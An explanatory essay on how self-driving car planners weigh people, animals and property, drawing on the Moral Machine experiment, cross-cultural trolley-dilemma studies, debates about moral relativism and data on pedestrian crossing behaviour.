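# How cultures and moral traditions weigh people, animals and property on the road, and what this means for programming driving ethics

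## What a driving system has to weigh, and three meanings of relativism

An automated driving system is the combination of sensors and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. Its designers have to decide how it treats everything the vehicle could hit or endanger, here called "road objects": pedestrians, cyclists, the occupants of vehicles, animals, parked cars and walls. People disagree, both between and within countries, about how much each kind of road object should count when a vehicle cannot protect them all. A system sold in many countries still has to act on some ranking, whether engineers wrote it down or the software learned it from examples of human driving. Roboticists can explain how a ranking gets into a car, and surveys can measure which rankings people prefer. Whether any ranking is right, and whether the right one could differ between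 countries, are questions for moral philosophy.

If a dog runs out in front of a car, the car can brake in its lane and probably hit the dog. It can swerve towards a cyclist, who may or may not get out of the way. Or it can swerve into a parked car, which spares the dog and the cyclist but damages somebody's property and jolts the passenger badly. No human being has to die, but most drivers would still say that some of these options are better than others, and they would not all choose the same one.

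### How a planner compares paths

Berk (2024), in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, lists the stages between sensor and steering wheel: perception, classification, prediction and path planning. Perception detects a shape and classification labels it, though shop mannequins, delivery robots and street advertisements with pictures of people can be mislabelled as pedestrians. Prediction estimates where each road object will be over the next few seconds. In an example from Goodall (2016), *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, a car is 90% confident that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and is 98% certain that its blind spot is clear. The planner, which compares possible paths and chooses one, has to use numbers like these to decide whether to change lanes.

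*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents one such planner, with published code. The planner first generates candidate paths. For every other road user, a neural network predicts the most likely movement and a bell-shaped probability distribution around it, which gives a collision probability *p* at each moment along each path. The planner then estimates the harm *H* of that collision on a scale from 0 to 1, using the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle and the point of impact. The harm formula was fitted to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body around them. Risk is *p* times *H*, and the highest value along a path is the path's risk for that person. If it can, the planner rules out every path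 whose risk exceeds a fixed ceiling. It picks the best-scoring path from the rest, follows it for one time step, and starts again.

"Cheapest" presupposes a cost function, a formula that adds up weighted harms and other penalties for each path. In its simplest form it looks like this:

$$C(u)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(u)\,H_i(u)+D(u)$$

Here *u* is a path, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of hitting road object *i* on that path, *H<sub>i</sub>* is how bad the collision would be, *w<sub>i</sub>* is how much harm to that kind of object counts relative to harm to other kinds, and *D* is the total penalty for delay and discomfort. If the dog's weight is zero, the only reason to brake for it is the bump to the passenger. If the weight is high enough, the planner will hit the parked car instead of the dog. If the weight is higher still and there is no parked car on the street, the planner starts to accept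 some risk to the cyclist to avoid the dog.

Geisslinger and colleagues' scale measures only injury to people. They deliberately leave out property damage because they think personal injury must clearly come first. A collision that kills the dog or ruins the parked car therefore scores zero if nobody is hurt. Their planner would presumably hit the dog, because the parked car is much heavier and hitting it is worse for the passenger. They say that different cultures may call for modifications, but leave open how far anyone should allow them.

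Other designs attach a number to each kind of bad event. Goodall reproduces an example from a Google patent, in which a car stuck behind a large truck considers moving left to get a view of the traffic light. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000, a collision with an oncoming vehicle 20,000, and losing useful information from a camera 10. Multiplying each magnitude by its probability in the example gives one unit for both a 0.001% chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 10% chance of losing the camera's view. Goodall warns that the figures are illustrations and may not resemble anything in a real car. They do show that designers who use a cost function accept that enough small nuisances can outweigh a remote chance of a death.

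A priority order blocks that trade by ranking the rules, so that a lower rule matters only when the options score the same on every higher rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a version from the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that returns zero if a path complies and a larger number the worse the violation. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane, the car cannot stop in time, and the only way round crosses a double line into an empty lane. "Do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line", so the car crosses. If the other lane instead has an oncoming vehicle, and avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranks above avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. The scheme does not rule out any path entirely, because the car still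 has to choose the least terrible outcome when all of them are terrible.

A strict ranking can also lead to bad choices. Goodall discusses a proposal under which a car gives first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. If a crash with another vehicle were likely, such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping, even though braking would lead to a slow and much milder collision. The ranking also has no category for dogs, so unless somebody adds one, a dog counts as an object, level with a parked car.

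Many newer systems contain no such list. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) traces the industry's move from separate, rule-based modules to neural networks that learn from the recorded driving of large fleets. Tesla's system has worked this way since version 12. These networks still have internal structure, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, but training optimises all of it for the final driving behaviour. An engineer may therefore be unable to find a number in the system that represents the weight given to a dog. Whether the car brakes for dogs will still depend largely on how the drivers in the training data treated them.

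### Whether such choices are too rare to matter

Public discussion of how to program driving ethics usually starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the self-driving version, the question is whom a car controlled by software should kill.

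Many people who build these cars think the question is silly. David Twohig, who used to work for the robotaxi company Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth in Caradisiac's August 2026 article *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* ("Self-driving cars will never choose who must live and die"). He argues that an automated car should in theory never get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident. *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) makes a more modest argument. If automated cars cut road deaths by 90%, they also cut trolley cases by 90%, and in the remaining cases the car would not have the ages and survival chances that a sophisticated answer requires.

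The point about knowledge is a strong objection to any scheme that ranks victims by age or occupation. The arithmetic is less convincing. Automation should be best at preventing crashes caused by drink, speed and inattention, but a dog bolting from behind a van causes a different kind of crash. Twohig's claim also holds only if the car always drives slowly enough to stop for anything that might appear, which would mean crawling past every row of parked vehicles.

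Even if real dilemmas almost never happen, ordinary driving still distributes risk all day long. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road, with a lorry coming the other way. The car can pass with a wide gap for the cyclist, which puts its own passengers closer to the lorry. It can pass midway between the two, or it can wait, which delays the passengers. Giving the cyclist more room takes safety or time from someone else, and the software applies the same policy on every such road. Geisslinger and colleagues explain their risk ceiling with a similar case, in which the car stays behind the cyclists because passing them is too dangerous and staying behind is possible.

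Goodall gives an example in which nobody is in visible danger. Another patent describes a car in the middle lane of a motorway, between a large truck and a small car. The car would edge away from the truck and towards the small car to lower the total risk. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, though none of them agreed to this transfer of risk. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the chief technology officer of the driving-software company Mobileye, told Berk that the trade-off between safety and speed affects 99% of the moral questions about automated vehicles. That is a reason to move the discussion away from dramatic crashes, but not to drop the weights.

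Animals are a more practical example, because they often run into roads and companies already have policies for them. David Margines of Waymo told Berk that the priority with large animals is to avoid them to reduce the risk of human injury, while for chipmunks and birds the software accounts for the danger of braking or swerving. Berk then asks about foxes, porcupines and pets, for which the answer is much less obvious.

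### Consequences, duties and relationships

Three families of moral reasoning recur in arguments about what the weights should be. The first is judging by consequences, which means asking which path leads to the least overall harm to everyone affected. Utilitarianism is the best-known theory of this kind, and Goodall traces risk management to it. If animal suffering counts as harm, the dog's suffering is added to the total with everyone else's.

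Deontology, which judges actions by duties and rights, limits what anyone may do to reduce total harm. A cyclist riding lawfully has a claim not to have a car steered at her in someone else's emergency, even if that would slightly reduce the total. The owner of the parked car also has a claim, though most people would call it weaker.

Judging by roles and relationships starts from who the parties are to each other, such as carrier and passenger, owner and dog, or two neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) discusses the work of the philosopher David Wong, who finds two broad approaches to morality in the world. One centres on relationships and the goods of family and community, and the other on rights and individual freedom. On the first approach, who owns the dog may matter a good deal.

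### Four claims about one dog

Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a researcher's proposal that the social contract which already governs human driving should extend to automated vehicles. But that contract differs from place to place. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", a quick turn across oncoming traffic that surprises people who have not lived in Boston. Shalev-Shwartz says that Mobileye can tune its software to the way people drive in each place, but adds that "just because we can do it, doesn't mean that we should." Whether it should is a dispute about relativism, a word that covers several claims people often confuse.

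Take two imaginary countries, A and B, and one moral judgement: the car ought to hit the parked car rather than the dog.

Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that societies differ in their basic moral beliefs. Here it would mean that most people in A accept the judgement, most people in B reject it, and this disagreement comes from a difference in basic moral beliefs. That last condition is hard to meet, because people in B might reject the judgement for other reasons. Perhaps stray dogs there carry rabies, or few owners have insurance and a wrecked car can cost a family its income. A and B may then share the same concern for human welfare but apply it to different circumstances. Surveys like the Moral Machine, in which people say whom a car should spare, usually don't record the reasons for their answers.

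Metaethical relativism holds that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a society or a set of values. On this view, the judgement about the dog is true relative to A's standards and false relative to B's, and there is no further fact about which country is right.

Normative relativism holds that we ought to tolerate or follow the moral standards of the society concerned. On this view, a manufacturer from A should let its cars in B hit the dog. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines the doctrine as forbidding us to pass judgement on or interfere with the practices of people who have adopted a different morality. A carmaker could tolerate B's standards by never selling a car there, but to follow them it has to program B's ranking into its own cars.

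Universalism is the view that an act's rightness does not depend on what a society believes about it. On this view, if the circumstances are the same, the car ought to do the same thing in both countries, even if public opinion differs between them. A universalist can still accept different behaviour where circumstances differ. For example, rabies in B might be an excellent reason to treat dogs differently there.

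Descriptive relativism could be true without making any of the other claims true. Even if a perfect survey showed that A and B disagree about the dog at the deepest level, one of them might still be mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that even unqualified disagreement does not directly establish metaethical relativism; the argument also needs the premise that reasoning could not resolve the dispute. The survey would not refute universalism either, since universalism is not a claim about what people believe. Drawing a conclusion from the survey about what the manufacturer should do would also require a moral premise, such as that people are entitled to set the rules for their own streets. A universalist could accept that premise.

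Metaethical relativism does not lead to tolerance either. Suppose A's moral code includes a duty to protect dogs everywhere, including abroad. Then "our cars should spare dogs in B" is true relative to A, and the theory provides no neutral standpoint from which A's engineers ought to defer to B. When they judge a car in B, the verdict also depends on whose standards apply. Under appraiser relativism, the more common version, the standards are those of the person judging. Under agent relativism, they are those of the person whose conduct is being judged, and it is unclear who that is when a car is built in A and driven in B. A universalist, meanwhile, can think that B is wrong about the dog and still hold that a foreign company should not overrule B with a software update.

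## Measuring how people in different countries rank those at risk

To find out whether real countries differ as the imaginary A and B do, researchers have to put the same choices to people in many countries. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, a website opened in June 2016 by a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had used it to make 39.6 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

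### What visitors to the site did

Each dilemma consisted of two pictures of a car that could not save everyone. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed a different group. Each group had one to five members drawn from twenty characters: men, women, children, old people, a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, executives, large people, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. They could press a button to read a description first.

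Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 included two on each of six contrasts: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit people against large people, and high social status against low. In every dilemma, the software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine factors gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

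No single visitor answered enough questions to reveal nine separate preferences, but the random mixing makes it possible to separate them across millions of answers. Old people were as likely as young ones to be in the car's path or to be crossing illegally, so those factors can't explain an overall tendency to spare the young.

### From clicks to an average effect

Awad and colleagues summarised each preference as an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in the probability that potential victims are spared when one of their features changes, averaged over the other features.

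Suppose 200 answers concern one pedestrian and one dog. In 100 dilemmas the dog is in the car's path, so the car spares the pedestrian by staying in its lane. In the other 100 the pedestrian is in its path, and the car has to swerve to spare her. Respondents spare the pedestrian 90 times in the first set and 70 times in the second. The effect of being human is then

$$\frac{90+70}{200}-\frac{10+30}{200}=0.80-0.20=0.60$$

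The same answers also give the effect of staying on course. Respondents kept the car in its lane 90 times in the first set and 30 times in the second, or 120 times out of 200, and made it swerve the other 80 times. The effect is therefore 0.60 minus 0.40, or 0.20. These respondents care a lot about the pedestrian and mildly dislike making the car swerve.

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) of zero means that the feature made no difference on average, and an AMCE of 1 means that it determined every choice. An effect of 0.60 could come from a population in which four people in five always spare the pedestrian and the fifth always spares the dog, or from one in which each person spares the pedestrian four times in five. An AMCE also can't be used as a weight in a cost function, because it doesn't measure how many dogs count for one pedestrian, or how much extra risk to the pedestrian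 would be acceptable to save the dog.

### What respondents preferred overall

The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The age effect was 0.49, so respondents spared the younger side in roughly three out of four dilemmas about age. They had weaker preferences for sparing people crossing legally, people of high status, fit people and women. The weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course.

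Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than an adult's. Respondents spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often. They spared the cat least often, followed by the criminal and then, slightly more often, the dog.

Almost half a million visitors also filled in a questionnaire about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics divided people into groups with opposite preferences. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, though the preference was stronger among women.

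### How 130 countries became three groups

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents, with samples ranging from 101 to 448,125 people. They first standardised each country's nine AMCEs by subtracting that effect's average over all countries and dividing by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the average age effect were 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a country at 0.45 would score −1.

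The team then calculated the distance between each pair of countries across all nine standardised scores and grouped the countries using Ward's method. This method starts with each country in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups, until all the countries are joined in a single tree. The tree had three large branches near the top.

The Western group contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern group contains Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, so the names are only loosely geographical.

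A procedure like this will produce groups from almost any data, so the groups need checking. They matched an existing map of world cultures much better than random groups would. They also reappeared when the team used only answers from people who had never opened the written descriptions, which makes translation an unlikely cause. But standardising makes small differences between countries on one preference count as much as large differences on another. The tree is therefore good evidence of which countries resemble each other, but not of how much they differ.

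### Differences of strength and differences of direction

Respondents in the Southern group had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets than the other groups, and unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. Preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern group than in the Western group, and stronger in the Southern group. The three groups hardly differed in their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally.

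Some of this variation correlates with differences in countries' culture, wealth, rule of law and income inequality. Respondents in individualistic countries, whose cultures emphasise the distinctive value of each person, had a stronger preference for saving the larger number. The preference for saving the young was weaker in collectivistic countries, where respect for older members of the community matters more. Respondents in richer countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally. Respondents in countries with more unequal incomes favoured high-status characters more.

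The rank correlations for these patterns are moderate, between about 0.3 and 0.5, and Awad and colleagues do not claim to have found the causes. Individualistic countries also tend to be rich and to have strong legal institutions. The team ran regressions to separate some of these influences, but a correlation between countries is weak evidence of why any individual answered as she did.

The groups described so far differ in the strength of their preferences, not in direction. The Southern preference for humans over pets, for example, is weaker but still favours humans. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, used the public data to build a benchmark for language models and found that in all 130 countries the effects favoured the larger group, the younger characters and those of higher status. Gender comes closest to an exception,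 because Awad and colleagues report a preference for sparing women in "nearly all" countries.

Anyone who looks up a country on the Moral Machine's public results portal can easily get the opposite impression. The portal shows rescaled scores for 117 countries:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{country's AMCE}-\text{lowest AMCE}}{\text{highest AMCE}-\text{lowest AMCE}}$$

The country with the weakest preference therefore always gets 0.00 and the one with the strongest gets 1.00, even if all of them are close together. Ng and Kasneci list the scores for four countries:

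| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| High status over low | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's AMCE for saving more lives is 0.374, which means that Japanese respondents saved the larger group in about 69% of cases, so the country's score of 0.00 does not show indifference to numbers. Under the formula, a score of 0.50 is the midpoint between the two extremes. Ng and Kasneci describe it as the median country, but the median could be well above or below that. The scores also depend on which other countries are in the table. Guernsey and Réunion have the strongest preferences for the young in the full data, and leaving them out moves some countries' age scores by as much as 0.12.

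### What the dilemmas left out

The site could not have presented the choice between a dog, a cyclist and a parked car. None of its characters rides a bicycle. The only animals are a dog and a cat, so the results don't cover cows, goats or deer. No scenario weighs property against a life, because both outcomes always kill at least one character, and a crash into a barrier matters only because it kills the passengers.

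Respondents also knew exactly who everyone was and who would die. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. They did not vary the relationship between the respondent and the victims, so nobody had to choose between a stranger and a spouse, though the team's earlier work had not found that this made much difference.

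The lack of uncertainty in the Moral Machine's scenarios is the most serious gap for anyone designing a planner, which spends nearly all its time on small risks. In Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, Edmond Awad imagines two car models that position themselves differently beside cyclists. After millions of miles, 80% of the people killed in accidents with the first model are cyclists and 20% are its own passengers, while the proportions are reversed for the second. Awad expects the first model to sell better. The Moral Machine's respondents did not have to choose which of the two they would allow on the road.

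### Who answered

Participants chose to visit the site, usually because they had heard about it in the media or from friends. Most were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. Among those who gave their details, only 27% were women. A sample of 39.6 million decisions makes random error tiny, but it doesn't correct for bias in who took part.

Awad and colleagues reply that when they reweighted the American answers to match the age, gender, income and education of the US population, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers. They also point out that the answers correlate with known cultural differences, which random noise would not produce. Finally, they argue that their respondents resemble the internet-connected people who are likely to adopt driverless cars first.

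The reweighting is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one country and cannot correct for differences between people who choose to play a game about car crashes and people who don't. The argument about early adopters is weaker. A car might hit old people, children or villagers without internet access, who have at least as much at stake as the buyers. Young graduates in different countries may also resemble each other more than their grandparents do, in which case the site understates the differences between countries. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as decisive.

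Small changes to the set-up can shift the answers too. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, gave American participants a simplified Moral Machine dilemma with one passenger and one pedestrian. Participants given five seconds to decide sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those given thirty seconds. Those who imagined themselves as the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian 32.4% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those who imagined themselves as the pedestrian. The preference for pedestrians over passengers is one of the weakest in the Moral Machine data and the one that did not hold after reweighting, so it would be unwise to base any driving rules on it.

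### Whether people would rather treat everyone equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which of two groups to save, so someone who thought a car should ignore gender still had to let either a man or a woman die. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this design makes people appear to prefer unequal treatment, and tested this on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain.

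About half of the participants had to choose between two options, such as saving men or saving women, and their answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine. The rest could also choose to treat the two groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of those with two options saved the women, but 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment. About 80% of this second group also wanted the car to treat children and old people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

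In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of participants preferred to allow a car on the road that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

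Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). The first two options in Bigman and Gray's main study mention killing, while the third mentions only treating lives equally. The third would sound much less attractive if it were described as killing children and old people indiscriminately. With the more neutral wording of the second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues also pointed out that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, the age effect would have been close to zero.

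Awad and colleagues also produced unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after their 13 dilemmas. It had a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, social status, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course, but not for species, number of lives, age or lawfulness. Social status was the only factor on which these settings contradicted people's choices in the dilemmas, where they had favoured high-status characters.

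The sliders are not neutral either, because each one started at an estimate of the visitor's own preference, calculated from the dilemmas she had just answered, and people tend to stay near a starting point. Still, the two methods produce more similar results than the exchange suggests. With either one, most people want to save the larger number and do not want a car to consider gender, fitness or status. The results differ on age, which has one of the largest effects in the original data. There, Bigman and Gray's question is closer to what a manufacturer needs to know, because a manufacturer writes a general rule rather than judging crashes one at a time.

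Their test is of limited use for comparing countries because it left out the choice between humans and animals and covered only two countries, both in the Western group. Their results don't show whether an option to treat people equally would shrink or enlarge the differences between Japan, Mexico and the United States.

### Whether opinion should guide policy

Some critics would object even to a perfect survey. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris accuses Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about what vehicles can decide and about the nature of morality and law. He reads them as proposing to find out what the public prefers, program cars to match, and then cite that preference as proof that the programming is acceptable. *Why the Moral Machine is a Monster* also attacks the idea of crowdsourcing guidelines for cars and calls the results "morally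 monstrous". Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) rejected the study's use for policy in *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, a letter to the journal that had published the study.

Goodall told Scientific American, for *Survey Polls the World*, that the public's answers suggest some unethical actions, "such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". People's opinions also depend on the role in which they are asked. The article reports that three of the Moral Machine researchers had earlier surveyed nearly 2,000 people, who said that a car should value occupants and pedestrians equally but that they would prefer to buy one that put the occupants first. A manufacturer that wanted to follow public opinion would have to choose between these opinions.

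Awad responds that the preferences are measured to anticipate how people will react, not to instruct programmers or regulators. He accepts that the public can be ill-informed and biased, and he finds the preference for high-status characters troubling. But if regulators forbid cars to distinguish by age, as German guidelines do, they should expect to have to explain themselves when a car kills a child.

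This is a reasonable defence of doing the survey, and Harris's reconstruction is harsher than most of what Awad and colleagues wrote. They said that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy. But near the end of the paper they look forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has decided what is right, which encourages Harris's reading. A regulator can use the data to predict which rules will cause protests in which countries, but not to determine which rules are right.

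### The same pattern in other dilemmas

Later studies used the trolley problem itself instead of cars. In the largest, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 70,000 people's answers to three versions of the problem, collected through a "Classic" section of the Moral Machine website. Switch is Foot's case, in which diverting the trolley kills one person instead of five. In Loop, the side track leads back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one worker on that track. In Footbridge, someone has to push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

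Averaged across countries, 81% of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied considerably. People in the United States were much more willing to sacrifice one person than people in China or Japan. But that comparison exaggerates the gap between East and West, because the United States was near the top of the Western countries and China and Japan were near the bottom of the Eastern ones.

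Awad and colleagues suggest that the differences between countries may stem from concern for reputation and have little to do with the value of life. Other research shows that people distrust someone who endorses killing one person to save five, and this distrust could be damaging in a society where it is hard to replace old friends with new ones. The team therefore compared their results with relational mobility, a measure of how easily people in a country can form new relationships. Across the 23 countries with data, people in countries with higher relational mobility were more accepting of the sacrifice, with correlations of 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. A handful of Asian countries accounted for most of the pattern, and about a third of all participants were young, college-educated men. The answers also came from the Moral Machine's own site, so they are not fully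 independent support for the earlier study.

For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) surveyed 27,502 people in 45 countries to test whether people everywhere judge a sacrifice more harshly when it requires personal force, such as a push. Participants rated how acceptable the action was from 1 to 9. Personal force lowered the rating by 0.59 points in the Western countries, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.10 in the Southern. The evidence for an effect was strong in each group, but the uncertainty ranges for its size overlapped.

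Earlier American research had found that force matters most when the victim's death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Bago and colleagues confirmed this in the Western countries, but their evidence was inconclusive in the Southern and Eastern ones. They had excluded 80.6% of their participants from the main analysis, mostly because those people already knew the trolley problem. When they included the people who knew it, the evidence became strong in the Southern countries but stayed inconclusive in the Eastern ones. They found no strong link between individualism and people's judgements, which is a reason for caution about the Moral Machine's correlations with individualism, even though the two studies used different questions.

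Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, ran a much smaller study, with 94 English and 94 Chinese participants, that helps show what such differences might be. For each dilemma, participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable and how likely they would be to carry it out themselves. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone. Both also gave higher estimates for how acceptable others would find the action than for how likely they were to do it themselves. Replacing death with a serious but temporary injury made no detectable difference in either group.

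The two groups gave similar estimates of what others would accept. But the Chinese participants were less likely to say they would act, so the gap between their two answers was wider. Jiang and Harvey suggest that Chinese participants gave more weight to the people who would disapprove. They call the idea speculative, and the statistical effect is small. The Chinese participants were also 13 years younger on average, and about half came through acquaintances of other participants. Still, the suggestion fits the finding about relational mobility. If some of the difference between countries comes from worry about being blamed for intervening, that part may not carry over to a car, where no bystander has to pull the lever.

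Another reason not to read these percentages as differences in how much people value lives is that people can refuse to sacrifice one person for five for different reasons. According to *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), they may care little about the overall outcome, be strongly attached to a rule against harming people, or be generally reluctant to act. The standard trolley problem can't separate these reasons, because saving more people always requires both breaking the rule and acting. Gawronski and Ng separate them by using four versions of each dilemma, including some where the rule requires action and some where doing nothing saves more people. The Moral Machine avoids part of this problem, because the larger group was sometimes in the car's path and sometimes not. The 42-country study does not, so lower acceptance in China could reflect any of the three reasons.

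### How a shared order can still lead to different verdicts

Across these studies, people in different countries mostly agree on which of two outcomes is worse but disagree about how much worse. One ranking could serve everywhere, with a few numbers adjusted for each market, as long as the outcomes differ in only one feature. For example, if a car can hit either one person or three, and the people are otherwise alike, respondents in every country lean toward sparing the three.

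Suppose instead that the choice is between one child and two old people. Most people in two countries may prefer both saving more lives and saving the young, yet reach opposite verdicts because the preferences differ in strength. Most will spare the child in a country where the preference for the young is the stronger of the two, and the two old people in a country where the preference for saving more lives is stronger.

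A priority order still requires somebody to decide whether age or numbers comes first, or whether age belongs on the list at all. A single AMCE for each feature can't show which real countries would disagree about the child and the two old people. To find out, researchers would need to compare each country's answers to that particular choice and let respondents say that age should not count.

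## Pedestrians and cyclists: who is thought to deserve protection

Suppose a car is about to hit one of two unprotected adults at 40 km/h. They are the same age and would suffer the same injuries. In the cost function, *p* and *H* are then equal for both, so the two can differ only in the weight *w*. Many people would still favour one, usually because that person was obeying traffic law, did not create the danger, is less able to look after herself, or belongs to a group that drivers like better. These reasons often conflict. A cyclist who rides through a red light has broken the law, but he brings far less danger to the junction than the car does, and some drivers already dislike cyclists.

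### What counts as breaking the rules

Respondents to the Moral Machine tended to spare people who were crossing legally, but what counts as legal varies from place to place. In Britain, pedestrians may cross almost any road except a motorway wherever they like, and walking past a red signal is not an offence. In Singapore, it is an offence to cross within 50 metres of a pedestrian crossing without using it. Some American jurisdictions have recently moved towards the British position. Since 2023, police in California may stop a jaywalker only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024, though people who cross between junctions must still give way to traffic.

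A car programmed to favour law-abiding people would therefore respond differently to the same step off the kerb in London and Singapore, even if people in both cities shared the basic moral belief that lawful road users come first.

People also behave differently under similar laws. France and Japan both prohibit crossing on red. Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, filmed pedestrians at three sites with traffic lights in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. Across 5,445 crossings, pedestrians went against the light 41.9% of the time in Strasbourg and 2.1% of the time in Nagoya. A rule that gave less protection to people crossing on red would therefore have affected a much larger share of pedestrians in Strasbourg. It would also have affected men more than women, since men crossed on red in 40.6% of their crossings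 and women in 25.7%.

Seven crossings are too few to represent two countries, and the films don't show what anyone thought about the rule. Someone who waits beside an empty road may simply not want other people to see her cross.

### How often drivers stop

Drivers also break the rules at crossings, and Japan has unusually good figures on how often. Article 38 of its Road Traffic Act requires drivers to stop for anyone using or about to use a pedestrian crossing. The Niigata Prefectural Lifelong Learning Centre's *NEWS LETTER* (2024) lists penalties including a 9,000 yen charge for drivers of ordinary cars and up to three months in prison.

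Every year since 2016, the Japan Automobile Federation has measured how often cars stop for pedestrians at crossings without traffic lights. Safety Japan's *なぜ長野県は「信号機のない横断歩道」の一時停止率が全国で最も高いのか？* ("Why does Nagano have the country's highest stopping rate?") describes the method. Federation staff try to cross 50 times at each of two undisclosed sites in every prefecture, standing in the same position and using the same timing. In 2023, according to Nagano Prefectural Police, 84.4% of cars stopped in Nagano, compared with 45.1% nationally. In Niigata, only 23.2% did. Drivers in the two prefectures face the same law and penalties.

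Stopping rates have also risen quickly. The national rate rose from 17.1% in 2019 to 61.1% by 2026, according to Oita Godo Shimbun's *信号機ない横断歩道の一時停止率* (2026) ("Stopping rates at crossings without traffic lights"). The most extreme case appears in *ずっと止まれる栃木県 啓発キャンペーン* (2026), a road-safety campaign leaflet by TEAM STOP TOCHIGI. Tochigi came last in the country in 2018, when 0.9% of cars stopped. After a local campaign, the rate reached 74.8% in 2023, then fell to 67.8% in 2025.

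Two sites are too few to describe a whole prefecture, but returning to the same sites each year makes the trend more believable. The campaign and the embarrassment of coming last probably changed what drivers in Tochigi expected of themselves and each other. This is a more likely explanation for the eightyfold rise in stopping over five years than a similar rise in how much they valued pedestrians. Stopping rates are therefore a poor measure of how much people value pedestrians.

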